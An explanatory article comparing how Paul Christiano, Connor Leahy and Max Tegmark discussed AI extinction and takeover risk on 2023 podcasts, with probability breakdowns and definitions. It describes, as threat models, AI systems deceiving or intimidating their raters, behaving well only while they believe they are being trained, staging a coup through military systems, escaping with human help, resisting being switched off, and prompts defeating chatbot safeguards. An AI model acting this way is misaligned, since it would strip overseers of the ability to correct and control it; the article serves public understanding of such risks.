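# How Paul Christiano, Connor Leahy and Max Tegmark Presented AI Risk on Podcasts in 2023

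## The speakers, the shows and the terms they used

In 2023, the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Connor Leahy and Max Tegmark argued publicly that advanced artificial intelligence could kill vast numbers of people or take control of the world from them. They made much of this argument in long podcast interviews. The subject had only recently reached a general audience, after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. About 100 million people had tried it by the following February. The three disagreed about how large the danger was, how soon it might come and what companies and governments should do about it, and they sounded very different from one another.

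Christiano, Leahy and Tegmark are usually compared with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety. On 20 February 2023 the podcast Bankless released a 98-minute interview with him titled *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He argued that nobody knows how to control in detail what goals a powerful AI ends up with, and that an AI far more capable than humanity, whose goals did not include people, would use the atoms in their bodies for something else. He also argued that researchers could not learn through repeated attempts, as they normally do in science, because the first serious failure would kill everyone. According to the episode's *Full Transcript*, he said a good outcome "looks like me being wrong". He was much less sure about the timing, suggesting three years or perhaps 15, and rated the danger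 from ChatGPT itself at zero. When the hosts asked who could argue the other side, he named Christiano first.

### The three speakers in 2023

Christiano earned a PhD in theoretical computer science at Berkeley and then ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI. There he led the research behind a paper on training AI systems from human preferences, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*, a staff page at an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit that had received a little over $260,000 in grants from the funder Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment Research Center*. METR began as an ARC project called ARC Evals. By the autumn of 2023 ARC was working with the large AI companies on how to tell when a model had become too dangerous to scale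 up further. Although Christiano was a critic of the industry, he also sat on the trust that would eventually choose most of the board of Anthropic, one of those companies, as the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, a post that NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes, and in August 2026 he announced a return to ARC.

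Leahy co-founded and led EleutherAI, an open-source volunteer group whose members built and studied large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT). By 2023 he had stopped working in the open and was chief executive of Conjecture, a venture-backed London company that kept its research closed. The episode notes to Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023) describe the change. In their launch statement of April 2022, Conjecture's founders named the payments entrepreneurs Patrick and John Collison and the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried among their backers, and explained that they had chosen a for-profit company with products on sale because it would let them grow faster. A sceptic could therefore say that Leahy had a commercial interest in people worrying about alignment, though one could as easily say that he had little to gain from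 frightening the public about AI while trying to sell AI products. Leahy ran Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risk.

Tegmark, the most established of the three, is a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He has more than 300 publications and two bestselling books, one of which, *Life 3.0*, is about a future with advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) biography of him also lists technical work on "mechanistic interpretability", the attempt to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal numbers. But in 2023 he mostly spoke as co-founder and public face of FLI, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, which had published the pause letter in March. He still leads it, and TIME's *Max Tegmark* (2026) reports that the institute has since called for a prohibition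 on developing superintelligent AI.

### The appearances

The comparison rests on nine episodes, all from 2023. Six of them are Leahy's.

- 19 January: Leahy on the FLI podcast, in *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets*, largely about what would count as human-level AI and why he expected it sooner than most people did.
- 26 January: Leahy on the FLI podcast, in *Connor Leahy on AI Safety and Why the World is Fragile*, with segments on slowing AI down and on regulation.
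- 2 February: Leahy on the FLI podcast, in *Connor Leahy on Aliens, Ethics, Economics, Memetics, and Education*, a lightning round.
- 13 April: Leahy on the FLI podcast, in *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation*, about GPT-4 (then OpenAI's newest model) and Conjecture's own research plan.
- 13 April: Tegmark on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in *Max Tegmark: The Case for Halting AI Development*.
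- 20 April: Leahy on the FLI podcast, in *Connor Leahy on the State of AI and Alignment Research*, which has a segment on Yudkowsky and Christiano.
- 24 April: Christiano on Bankless, in *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano*, which had gone up on the show's own site two days before.
- 22 June: Leahy on Clearer Thinking.
- 31 October: Christiano on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

Bankless is a show for cryptocurrency investors, on which Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman interview one guest from a prepared agenda. Their two-hour interview with Christiano came two months after Yudkowsky had recommended him. Dwarkesh Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast offers one-to-one technical interviews for people who follow AI closely. He spoke to Christiano for three hours, opening with a question he had already asked leading figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Lex Fridman Podcast has a mass audience and covers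 a wide range of subjects in each conversation. The outline for Tegmark's interview, which lasted nearly three hours, includes alien civilisations, consciousness and nuclear winter. Clearer Thinking is for general listeners who like arguments. Its host, Spencer Greenberg, raises the objections a newcomer would, and he began with Leahy by asking why nobody would simply switch a dangerous AI off. The FLI podcast, hosted by Gus Docker, offers relaxed interviews for people already interested in large-scale risks. It belongs to Tegmark's institute, so Leahy gave five of his six interviews on a show sympathetic to his views.

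### The terms

*AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly all the mental work a person can, such as a single system that could learn any desk job in a company. Speakers use the term more loosely. Leahy told Docker in January that it was a marketing term, then offered two definitions. Under the strict one, an AGI faced with the problem of how proteins fold would invent AlphaFold, the specialised program that Google's DeepMind laboratory built to predict protein shapes. Under the weak one, an AGI can learn any task to human level with a reasonable amount of computing power and effort. Leahy liked to argue that GPT-3, a model from 2020, already met this definition. Two people using these different definitions could give dates for AGI many years apart even if they agreed about the technology.

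*Superintelligence* is AI much better than the best humans at almost everything. Yudkowsky illustrated this on Bankless with the chess program Stockfish. A human player can confidently predict that Stockfish will win but cannot predict its next move, because anyone who could would play as well as it does. A superintelligence would have that advantage over people in science, business and war too.

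*Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. Yudkowsky's test case was asking an AI to make a copy of a strawberry, identical down to its cells, without destroying the world as a side effect. The task needs an AI clever enough to invent new technology, and he thought nobody knew how to make such a system do only what it was asked. One partial tool is *RLHF*, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped invent. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first is then trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. If raters keep preferring a polite refusal to instructions for making a bomb, the chatbot learns to refuse. Much of the disagreement among these speakers is about whether the chatbot also learns to want what its makers want.

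An *AI takeover* happens when AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies. Christiano told Patel that he typically pictures a future in which AI systems run companies and fight wars on people's behalf. If those systems stopped taking instructions and nobody could make them obey, that would be a takeover. *Existential risk* covers both human extinction and a permanently ruined future, so it includes a takeover that people survive but can never reverse.

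This matters for *p(doom)*, a person's stated probability of disaster from AI, because the speakers do not all mean the same disaster. Suppose two guests each say 20%, one thinking of extinction and the other of any takeover. The first is more pessimistic, because the second's 20% includes cases in which people survive under AI control. The Bankless hosts asked Christiano about "death by AI", which is narrower than either takeover or existential risk. *Timelines* are estimates of when AI of a stated ability will arrive. Patel summarised Christiano's as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, whereas Yudkowsky gave a range of years without probabilities.

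Two of the terms name policies. The *pause letter* is FLI's open letter of March 2023, in which it asked AI companies not to train systems stronger than GPT-4 for six months. A *responsible scaling policy* (RSP) is a company's own commitment to stop, or add safeguards, when its models reach stated danger levels. For instance, a company might promise to hold back any model that could walk an amateur through making a biological weapon until it could reliably block such requests. ARC Evals published its account of the idea in late September 2023, about a month before Christiano discussed it with Patel.

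*Hedging* means stating a claim together with its degree of confidence, conditions and limits. When Patel asked for a concrete picture of a good world after AGI, Christiano first explained why concrete answers to that question tend to sound silly. He asked how good a world Patel had in mind, said he would describe an achievable one rather than an ideal one, and only then described it.

### Manner and content

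A speaker's manner includes his hedging, tone and vocabulary. His content is what he forecasts and what he wants done. The two are easy to confuse, because a frightening forecast in a calm voice can pass for a mild one. In an exchange on Clearer Thinking, Leahy softened his manner but barely changed his content. He said that "we have no idea" how neural networks work inside. When Greenberg suggested that this was an exaggeration, Leahy agreed and amended it to "basically no idea", adding cheerfully that the change was not a large one.

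Even the opening parts of the interviews only partly support treating Christiano as the hedger, Leahy as the alarmist and Tegmark as the policy advocate, so these labels are starting hypotheses. Leahy told Docker in January that AGI could also be the best thing ever to happen to humanity, if people built it properly. Christiano dropped his qualifications when Patel asked about handing the world over to machines. He said that if a company could cope with its AI only by being ready for that handover, it should not have been building the technology. Tegmark was a working scientist as well as a campaigner. Yudkowsky, who is not known for hedging, would not commit himself on dates.

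The shows differed as well as the guests, and some of what sounds like personality may be a response to the question. Bankless asked Christiano how likely death by AI was straight after the introduction, so he had to begin by giving probabilities or declining to. Greenberg opened by asking Leahy why the danger might lie in the near future, which more or less invites urgency. Fridman spoke to Tegmark three weeks after the pause letter, when it was major news. The transcripts also differ in how much they were edited. Patel first published an uncorrected machine transcript that keeps Christiano's every "kind of" and "sort of", whereas the Yudkowsky transcript was lightly edited, so a count of hedging words would be higher in the unedited text.

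Some comparisons partly separate the guests' habits from the hosts' influence. Bankless interviewed both Yudkowsky and Christiano, with the same hosts and listeners, so differences between those episodes probably come from the guests. Christiano and Leahy each appeared on two shows, and habits that persist across both are likely to be their own. Tegmark's only conversation is with Fridman, so his podcast manner is the hardest of the three to distinguish from his host's.

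## Paul Christiano: probabilities with stated limits

Christiano told Bankless that the chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead was 10–20%. He also said that the overall chance of "doom" shortly after AI reached human level might be as high as 50-50. These figures look inconsistent at first, and Bove (2023), in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*, reported both without explaining how they fit together.

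The two figures are consistent because they are probabilities of different outcomes. The first covers only outcomes in which AI takes control and a great many people die. Christiano used "doom" to mean something closer to existential risk, including some futures in which AI never takes over and most people live.

Before the end of April, Christiano published a short post giving his probability estimates. He said he wrote it largely because he had quoted a few figures on a podcast and seen people misinterpret them.

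### How the figures add up

In the post, Christiano separates dying from having a bad future and breaks the total probability of each into parts. He uses "powerful AI" to mean AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Parts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 15% by systems that humans build; 7% by smarter systems that those systems go on to build | 22% |
| Most humans dead within ten years of powerful AI | 11% through a takeover; 9% through other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism | 20% |
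| Humanity's future irreversibly damaged within ten years of powerful AI | 22% takeover; 9% mass death without a takeover; 15% other damage, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or people driving themselves crazy | 46% |

The 46% includes the 20%, so the two totals can't be added together. The remaining 26 points, more than half of Christiano's "doom", cover futures in which humanity has lost its prospects but most people are still alive ten years on. Of those, 11 points are takeovers without mass death and 15 are the other kinds of damage.

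On Bankless, Christiano put "doom" at up to 50-50, which is close to the 46% in the table. The table's 11% is near the bottom of the range he gave on air for takeover with many or most people dead, though "many" is a looser condition than "most", which he defined as more than half of humanity. The other 54% includes futures that are dreadful but not irreversible, so it is not his chance of a good future. One reader pointed out that a dictator might use AI to rule for a thousand years and then fall.

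Christiano attached several limits to these estimates. He asked readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", which is less precision than it takes to tell 20% from 30%. The second digits in 22% and 46% are there only because those figures are sums. He wrote that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything in between. Only the 15% for takeover by systems that humans build had much to do with his day job, and he did not recommend deferring to him even on that. He described himself as someone who had thought a bit in passing about everything else, including the risks that make up the other two-thirds or so of the 46%.

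Christiano's estimates assume that people try to prevent disaster, which matters a great deal to anyone using them to set policy. When a reader argued that a bad outcome was at least 95% likely unless society changed radically, Christiano replied that he might put takeover at 50% with no policy effort at all, compared with 22% under realistic efforts. He then corrected himself, saying that the 50% was for systems that humans build and should be compared with 15%. If nobody ever made any effort, he put the probability of an eventual takeover at perhaps 80–90%. He also doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent idea, because companies would take some precautions just to make a good product.

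Christiano explained where he still disagreed with the reader. He had very little idea how serious a problem takeover would turn out to be, and no argument had yet persuaded him that it was the strong default. He added that someone confident that the problem was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover figures. Reading Christiano's 15% as the risk of doing nothing understates his view by a factor of more than three.

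### A date, and for what

Christiano showed the same habits in his interview with Patel six months later. Patel asked when AI would be capable of building a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around a star that captures its energy. Christiano said this was a slightly odd way to put it, since such a project depends on a whole civilisation's physical infrastructure. He took it to mean capturing roughly a billion times more energy than all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and on that definition he gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He added that these numbers were six or nine months old and that he had not revisited them.

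Readers of the notes to Patel's episode could miss how demanding this capability is, because the notes describe the figures as "relatively modest timelines" and do not mention Dyson spheres. Christiano thought that building one by 2030 would require AI to be doing human jobs within about three or four years of the interview. His probability of human-level AI by around 2027 therefore had to be at least 15%.

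Patel asked why the figure was not higher, given that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, seemed to expect human-like systems much sooner. Christiano said AI was improving so quickly that it was hard to name anything it would be unable to do. But he also said there was little evidence yet that it could do very useful mental work, there was no good trend to extrapolate, and things generally take longer than people expect.

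Patel then changed the unit from years to model generations and asked about two more jumps in scale, to something like a GPT-6. Christiano split the question in two:

1. Would such a system be smart enough to match people in the ways that matter? He guessed 50%.
2. If it were, could it go straight into people's jobs, without companies first having to gather special training data and rearrange how they work? He guessed 50% again.

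Multiplying the two gives a 25% chance of a drop-in replacement for a human worker. Christiano wanted to lower that figure to account for deliberate slowdowns, companies being bad at using the technology, and the possibility that nobody would build systems that large within three or four years. He said all these numbers were "pretty made up".

A little later he noticed that working forwards from those two halves to the Dyson sphere would give him something like 60% by 2040, though he had just said 40%. He said he had no idea which of the two he would endorse on reflection. Near the end of the interview Patel asked how his forecasts had changed since he began thinking about AI in about 2010. In 2011 he had expected no "insane" AI for ten years, and after that a chance rising towards 1% a year. In 2019 he gave about 10% by 2030 and 25–30% by 2040. He decided that he had been too slow to raise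 his 2040 number, and that it should probably be higher than 40%. He was fairly content with 15% for 2030, since AI's progress had made that date more likely but each passing year without such AI had made it less so.

Over three hours, listeners therefore heard 40%, then 60%, then "even higher". Christiano pointed out the apparent inconsistency himself, and it was visible only because he had shown his steps.

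Christiano also expressed his disagreements as probabilities. Patel had earlier interviewed the researcher Carl Shulman, who described an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software. Christiano guessed that Shulman would give about 60% to some very fast scenario to which he himself would give 20 or 30%. He traced much of the gap to uncertainty about whether each doubling of research effort would at least double the output of the AI researchers, which is necessary for the process to keep going. He put the chance that software alone could sustain an explosion at about 50%, but added that Shulman had thought about the evidence more than he had, so perhaps he should defer to Shulman more.

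### A takeover after AI is everywhere

On Bankless, Christiano said that if AI killed people, it would most likely be after companies and governments had already put it to work everywhere, rather than "out of the blue". If all those systems were trying to kill people, he said, they would certainly succeed. He expected a more gradual run-up than Yudkowsky did, with "something more like a year's transition" from impressive systems to accelerating change, as Al-Sibai reported in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*.

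He gave Patel a fuller version, starting with two ways a system might come to work against people. In the first, developers train a system to earn high ratings in many situations, and it learns to look for whatever earns a high rating in any new one. Once it is in use, the most effective way to get a high rating is to seize control of the rating process by deceiving or intimidating the people who run it. In the second, the system has a goal unrelated to ratings. It behaves well in training because it understands that it is being trained, and stops when it works out that training is over. He expected the second kind to appear later, but put the chance of it in GPT-5, which did not yet exist, at no less than one in a thousand.

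In Christiano's scenario, takeover then follows from people's dependence on AI systems. The systems write code that people only roughly understand, run businesses whose customers are mostly other AI systems, and trade with one another. People can see whether a system made money, and they can train it to make more, but they no longer understand why a decision was a good one. This could go on for a fair amount of time before something plainly bad happens. People may then be able to correct the systems responsible. If they can't, the failures escalate quickly.

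When Patel asked what that escalation would look like, Christiano warned that any concrete story he told would be very improbable in itself. In the story he gave, armies have come to rely on AI, and the AI systems carry out something like an ordinary coup. People cannot switch off their own robot army in the middle of a war because the other side has one too.

Patel suggested that this depended on countries and companies racing each other. Christiano partly agreed, but said he was describing the story he thought most likely, and that worse could follow later even without a race. He said Yudkowsky avoids talking about killer robots to make clear that a world without them would still be in trouble a few months later. AI systems might eventually be able to stop people from turning them off, but well before that, competition would put anyone who turned them off at too great a disadvantage. Competition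 would also explain why anyone had used such poorly understood systems in the first place, since each developer could point to a more reckless rival.

He also did not think restraint would remove the danger. If governments agreed to keep AI out of their armed forces, the agreement would not bind an AI that escaped, and that AI's advantage would grow as the technology improved. He thought it would probably have human help. In his median scenario, some people give the AI systems computers to run on or legal cover in a friendly country. Patel assumed the AI would have to trick these people. Christiano doubted it, because a fair number of people might accept a risk of takeover in the tens of percent, and some might accept takeover even if it was certain, provided it was unclear whether anyone would die.

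### Whether a takeover would kill people

That led Patel to ask for the odds, which he knew Christiano had given online. "I've certainly guessed," Christiano replied. Patel said it was a significant percentage, and Christiano answered, "I gave like 50 50." This is the 11% out of 22% in the April post. One reader noticed that the two percentages are not exactly comparable, because the 11% covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI and the 22% has no stated time limit. Christiano told another reader that nearly all the takeover risk fell within those ten years, and that his views were not precise enough for the distinction to matter.

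Christiano began with why an AI might kill people. It might be at war with them, its weapons or industry might destroy what they needed to live, or it might want to remove a threat. But he thought it would have only a weak incentive to kill more than a small fraction of them, because it could take away their power and nearly all their property without doing so. When Patel raised Yudkowsky's point that an AI could use people's atoms for something else, Christiano answered that there are not many atoms in humans.

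He then gave two reasons why an AI might spare people. The simpler one is that its motives would probably be messy, like human motives, and might include a mild preference against murdering people who already exist. Keeping them alive would take only a tiny part of its resources, so a mild preference could be enough.

The other argument comes from decision theory, and Christiano himself called it weird. An AI that seems to have defeated humanity cannot be sure that its victory is real. It might be inside a simulation run by people who succeeded in building safe AI and want to know how other AIs would have behaved. Those people could adopt a policy of giving a small reward, say a billionth of the universe, to any AI that would have spared humanity. Killing everyone would gain the AI almost nothing if its victory is real and would lose it the reward if it is in the simulation, so sparing people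 is the better bet. Christiano thought that this argument "probably does carry the day", which is an unusually firm judgment for him.

The exchange shows why separate estimates are useful. Yudkowsky presented takeover and extinction as practically the same event. Christiano treated the step between them as an open question with arguments on both sides, so a listener could accept everything he said about takeover and still reject what he said about survival. Separating the two also made him sound more reassuring than he was. He told readers of his post that a world in which AI systems did not care much about people seemed pretty bad for people in expectation, and that the chance of everyone literally dying made little difference to his own priorities.

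### The objection about his own work

The most personal challenge concerned RLHF, which OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT. ChatGPT had made AI front-page news, and billions of dollars had followed. Patel supposed that Christiano must think RLHF had been worth it, and added, "I guess you're hedging here about what is the reason that it's worth it?"

Christiano thought slower AI development was good overall, but that slowing it at that particular moment was less valuable because the shock of ChatGPT had prompted governments to start preparing. Without ChatGPT, a later model would probably have caused the same shock, leaving less time before AI became dangerous. He still guessed, without being sure, that ChatGPT's publicity had been harmful on balance. But he thought alignment research reduced the risk of takeover significantly before it sped AI up by as much as a year, so he concluded that the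 work had been worth doing.

Christiano had already conceded that making AI do what its owners want also makes it more useful to an authoritarian government, which would no longer need the cooperation of large numbers of people. If alignment were bad enough, he said, people might not build AI systems at all. He accepted that this was a reason for concern about alignment research in general, including his own, but thought that giving it up would sacrifice more than most other ways of making AI safer. In his view, anyone worried about AI should first restrict other parts of the technology, such as computing power.

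Patel still did not understand how alignment research could do net harm by speeding AI up if slowing down was good because it allowed time for alignment. Christiano agreed that if this were the only reason to slow down, alignment research could never do net harm. He said it could only do so because the world was also using the time for other things, such as making policy. He typically met objections this way, granting the part he thought was true and then saying which assumption the conclusion depended on.

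### What he asked for

Patel then proposed a thought experiment in which all AI research, including alignment research, stopped for ten years. Christiano thought this would be quite good, provided that everyone knew about the pause in advance and could use it to build institutions. He found a shorter slowdown less attractive. If companies lost a year now, he guessed, they would make up half or two-thirds of it later by making the easy improvements faster. He still thought a pause at that time would be good on balance, but that it would do more harm than good if companies kept building chips and data centres throughout.

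His practical request was that AI companies adopt responsible scaling policies and, above all, notice when their models were becoming dangerous.

He was much blunter about AI systems that might have interests of their own. He saw a significant chance that developers would eventually build systems that it would be seriously wrong to mistreat, and he was too unsure to rule this out entirely for existing models. He most disliked the prospect of companies granting that their systems might be persons and still making vast numbers of them for profit, which he called a "crazy slave trade". He thought a developer that did not know whether this was happening should stop building such systems until it understood what it was doing. He thought the same of a developer whose system might want to rebel, even if the developer was confident of preventing it.

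In these passages, Christiano hedged mainly about facts, such as whether models have experiences, how hard takeover is to prevent, and when capable systems will arrive. He rarely hedged about what a company should do if the worrying answer turned out to be true. Most of his strongest statements begin with "if", so he sounds alarmist when a reporter leaves out the condition and undecided when the reporter quotes only that.

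### What the manner gains and costs

The best argument for speaking this way is that a listener can find the exact point of disagreement. A listener might accept Christiano's 50% for whether a GPT-6 would be smart enough, but raise the second 50% to 90% because they think companies would put it to work with hardly any trouble. The chance of a drop-in worker would then rise from 25% to 45%, and both people would know that they disagree about how easily companies could use the system. A plain statement that such systems were or were not coming soon would make that disagreement much harder to find.

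Christiano also applied the method to his own research, whose prospects he had reason to inflate. ARC was trying to define what counts as an explanation of a neural network's behaviour, precisely enough for a computer to check. He gave Patel the example of a model that never stabs anyone, but only because it always believes that someone is watching. An explanation of its good behaviour would have to include that belief, so software could raise an alarm the first time the belief was absent, before the model had done anything. When Patel, impressed, invited him to recruit listeners, Christiano put the chance of complete success at 10 to 20% and said that a student who spent two years on the work had a good chance of proving nothing. He thought it would be a "terrible career move" outside theoretical computer science, and he wanted the field as a whole to put more effort into a rival approach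 than into his own.

Christiano also spoke this way outside interviews. In February 2023 he opened a workshop talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, by warning that it would be "a little bit on the crazier end" and telling the audience to feel free to object. Those listeners were about to spend a day with him and had the chance to object, but a podcast audience doesn't, and several of the drawbacks of his approach follow from that.

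One problem is that Christiano's answers could be long. In the exchange about RLHF, he began his answer at about 1:25:50 and reached his verdict nearly two minutes later. Patel knew the field and had prepared carefully, but he lost track and interrupted to ask whether Christiano was talking about ChatGPT or RLHF. By the end, Christiano himself called it an "overall too long answer". On Bankless, the segment on the odds of death by AI took up about two minutes of a nearly two-hour episode, and even the show's own newsletter did not convey his conditions well. Hoffman, in *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, reduced the answer to a 10–20% chance of misalignment with "a catastrophic outcome for the human race". This omits the higher figure, which "catastrophic" describes better.

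A careful manner can also lead listeners to trust claims they can't check. Patel admitted at the end that he had needed weeks to understand ARC's research, and that he had persisted because he trusted Christiano enough to think there was probably something in it. When he asked how to detect bullshit, Christiano replied that, for work like his own, most people could not tell without either putting in a great deal of effort or deferring to someone else. Christiano's candour about uncertainty is good evidence that he was sincere, but it gives listeners little reason to think 15% is nearer the truth than 1% or 60%.

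Christiano used mild language to describe extreme possibilities. He told Bankless "I take it quite seriously" about a 10–20% chance that AI would take over and leave many or most people dead. He told Patel that forecasting would become easier once AI systems were doing real jobs, because economists could measure how fast their value was growing. The drawback of this data, he said, was that by then the world might be "two years from the end of days". He also joked about his "nice, moderate" position between people who think AI will transform everything at once and people who think everything takes forever. He gave a 15% chance that AI would expand industry by a factor of about a billion within a little over six years.

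## Connor Leahy: urgency and plain warnings

Christiano gave listeners percentages, whereas Leahy usually told them what he expected to happen. "I expect us to die," he said in the Future of Life Institute episode of 20 April 2023, without giving a probability. He said death was the default outcome because of decisions people had made, and that they could still make different ones.

He set out his reasoning most fully two months later on Clearer Thinking. He argued that people control the planet because they are intelligent, and that companies are building machines that will be more intelligent. A machine pursuing almost any goal, he said, will do better with more energy, more resources and nobody in its way, so by default it will take power from the people around it. Leahy thought this was easy to follow, and in the Future of Life Institute episode of 19 January he described his mother agreeing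 with each step. He said the people who resisted were often clever and had made science their identity.

### Why he thought the danger was near

When Greenberg asked why the threat was not a hundred years off, Leahy answered "I mean, look around, lol" and listed GPT-4, voice cloning, deepfakes and AutoGPT, a program that lets GPT-4 pursue a goal by itself. Greenberg wanted a more specific case, so Leahy predicted that the next two years would bring at least as much progress as the last two, and that the two years after that would bring even more. He thought any remaining obstacles were "just engineering", and he said the heads of the leading laboratories also thought AGI was close. He argued that anyone who disagreed should explain why progress would stop.

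The extrapolation is a real argument that events could prove wrong, but the appeal to the laboratories is weaker. Leahy had just said that sceptics in the technology industry had an incentive not to believe in the danger, but laboratory heads have an incentive too, because they raise money on the promise that AGI is close. Shifting the burden of proof doesn't help either, because the claim that progress will continue is as much a forecast as the claim that it will stall. He also didn't say how much progress it would take to get from GPT-4 to a system that could kill everyone.

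In January he had given Future of Life Institute listeners a more specific forecast, which he called a "joke timeline" for AGI: 30% within four or five years (by January 2027 or January 2028), 50% by 2030 or 2035, and 99% by 2100. He put a 1% chance on AGI having already arrived unnoticed. He thought AI was two to five insights short of strong AGI, the kind that could invent AlphaFold. He expected each insight to be about as hard to find as the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, and thought that with bad luck researchers could find all five in a year.

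Leahy explained only part of how he reached these figures. By about 2019, AI had so often done things he thought it couldn't that he had come to expect more surprises. Someone who expects future evidence to shorten their timelines should shorten them straight away, so he did. He kept the rest of his method to himself because it included what he believed AI still lacked, and he worried that saying so in public would help people build it. He conceded that he had only a "folk theory" of intelligence and was probably wrong about the missing pieces. Leahy withheld the most important steps in his reasoning, so listeners couldn't find the step they disagreed with, as they could with Christiano.

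In the same episode he called predicting intelligence "kind of a fool's errand", since there is no theory for predicting which abilities a network will gain as it grows. That is as good a reason to distrust a 30% chance of AGI within five years as it is to distrust anyone who is sure AGI is a century away, which may be why he called the five-year timeline a joke.

Leahy gave no considered probability of disaster, though in the 20 April episode he put the chance that OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would be the one to build transformative AI, if nothing changed, at 70 or 80%. The machine transcript has him giving the current path a "100% team chance", presumably a mishearing of "doom", but he said it in passing while discussing whether the military could make things any worse. The nearest he came to a testable forecast was that the world would end before more than 10% of cars on the street were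 autonomous, but he gave no date. He also told Docker that he wouldn't bet real money on when AI would do real science, because he didn't expect the bet to pay out.

### What nobody knows about the networks

Greenberg got Leahy to soften "no idea" to "basically no idea", but Leahy had an argument for the phrase. Programmers write the instructions that ordinary software follows, whereas neural networks, Leahy told Clearer Thinking, are "more like they're grown". A network is a list of billions of numbers, and if ChatGPT gives a bad answer, no engineer can find what led to it and correct it. He kept using the comparison, and Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024) has a chapter called "AI is grown, not written".

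His main evidence, which he credited to the blogger Scott Alexander, was that Twitter users got round ChatGPT's safeguards in two hours, even though OpenAI had some of the best engineers in the world and had tried hard to stop it from saying bad things. Leahy did not blame negligence. He said that he knew many people at OpenAI and that they were brilliant, but that nobody had solved the scientific problem.

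Leahy gave a stranger example from Conjecture's own research on 26 January, in the episode transcribed as Future of Life Institute's *Introduction to AI Alignment and Safety*. His colleagues asked two versions of a GPT model for a random number and looked at the probability each gave to every possible answer. One spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while the other put almost all of it on two numbers. Leahy assumed that nobody at OpenAI had meant to give the model favourite numbers, and he wondered what else training had put there by accident. He volunteered that his team had first blamed RLHF and had apparently been wrong, and that newer models no longer had the quirk.

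Leahy dismissed RLHF itself completely. If a chatbot threatens a user and a rater gives it a thumbs down, he said in the 20 April episode, the model might learn not to threaten people, not to get caught threatening them, or to use fewer full stops. It probably learns some mixture of these, and nobody can tell which by looking. He compared the process to "clicker training an alien" and said there was no chance it would make a powerful system safe. He was "pretty certain" that Christiano, who had helped invent RLHF, would also say it was not a solution to alignment.

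These examples are good evidence that developers cannot guarantee how their systems will behave, but much weaker evidence that a more capable system would pursue a fatal goal. Greenberg came close to raising this issue when he asked whether a really intelligent AI wouldn't simply know what people meant. Leahy called it a great point and said the problem was whether the AI would care. He said ChatGPT could describe its makers' intentions quite well, but would ignore them when a user typed in a prompt designed to defeat its training. He never estimated how often training would produce a system that didn't care.

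Docker asked what would show that OpenAI was getting something right. Leahy answered that nobody on the internet should be able to find a single prompt that made the model say something OpenAI didn't want it to. Docker objected that companies suffer data breaches all the time and the world survives. Leahy replied that it survives because the systems hackers break into cannot kill everyone. A small hole in a wall may not matter if attackers probe at random, but it matters a great deal if something very intelligent is looking for it.

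### AutoGPT and the off switch

AutoGPT works by running GPT-4 in a loop. The user types a goal, and the program prompts GPT-4 to break it into steps, carries out the first one, then feeds the result back to GPT-4 to get the next step. An early version came with the example goal of making as much money as possible. Leahy told Clearer Thinking that he had once asked AutoGPT for an impressive piece of science. It searched Google for promising fields, opened a link, chose cancer research, saved a note about a class of compounds to its long-term memory and started looking for papers. Leahy approved each command, although the program also had a "continuous mode" that skipped this check.

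"AutoGPT-type systems are the way I expect the world to end," Leahy said, but immediately added that he did not mean this exact system. He said such programs were not yet intelligent, coherent or autonomous enough to threaten humanity's existence. He thought it was "just a matter of time" before they were, but again didn't say how long.

AutoGPT was much better evidence about how people would use AI. Leahy distinguished "old school" arguments for AI risk from "new school" ones. He said sceptics of the old arguments had answered that nobody would be silly enough to connect a powerful AI to the internet, and Yudkowsky had played the part of a boxed-in AI to see whether he could talk someone into letting it out. By 2023 hobbyists were connecting language models to everything they could, and some people on Twitter were trying to use AutoGPT to kill as many people as possible. Greenberg could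 hardly believe this, but Leahy said he had met them on Twitter. He didn't think they were clever enough to build AGI, but he said no safety plan should depend on such people not existing.

He answered the question about the off switch in both styles. In the old-school version, someone tells a robot to fetch coffee as fast as possible. It smashes through a wall, and its owner reaches for the button. The robot compares a future in which it gets switched off with one in which it fetches the coffee, and it stops its owner, even though it has no will to live. In the new-school version, nobody presses the button, because companies' share prices depend on deploying AI widely and hobbyists run open-source models on their own machines. Greenberg added that off switches would do little good if 90% of companies installed them and the other 10% didn't.

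The robot story assumes a machine that plans single-mindedly towards one goal, and people disagree about whether training produces such machines. The new-school version doesn't need that assumption, and it is close to what Christiano told Patel, that competition would make switching AI off too damaging long before AI could physically prevent it.

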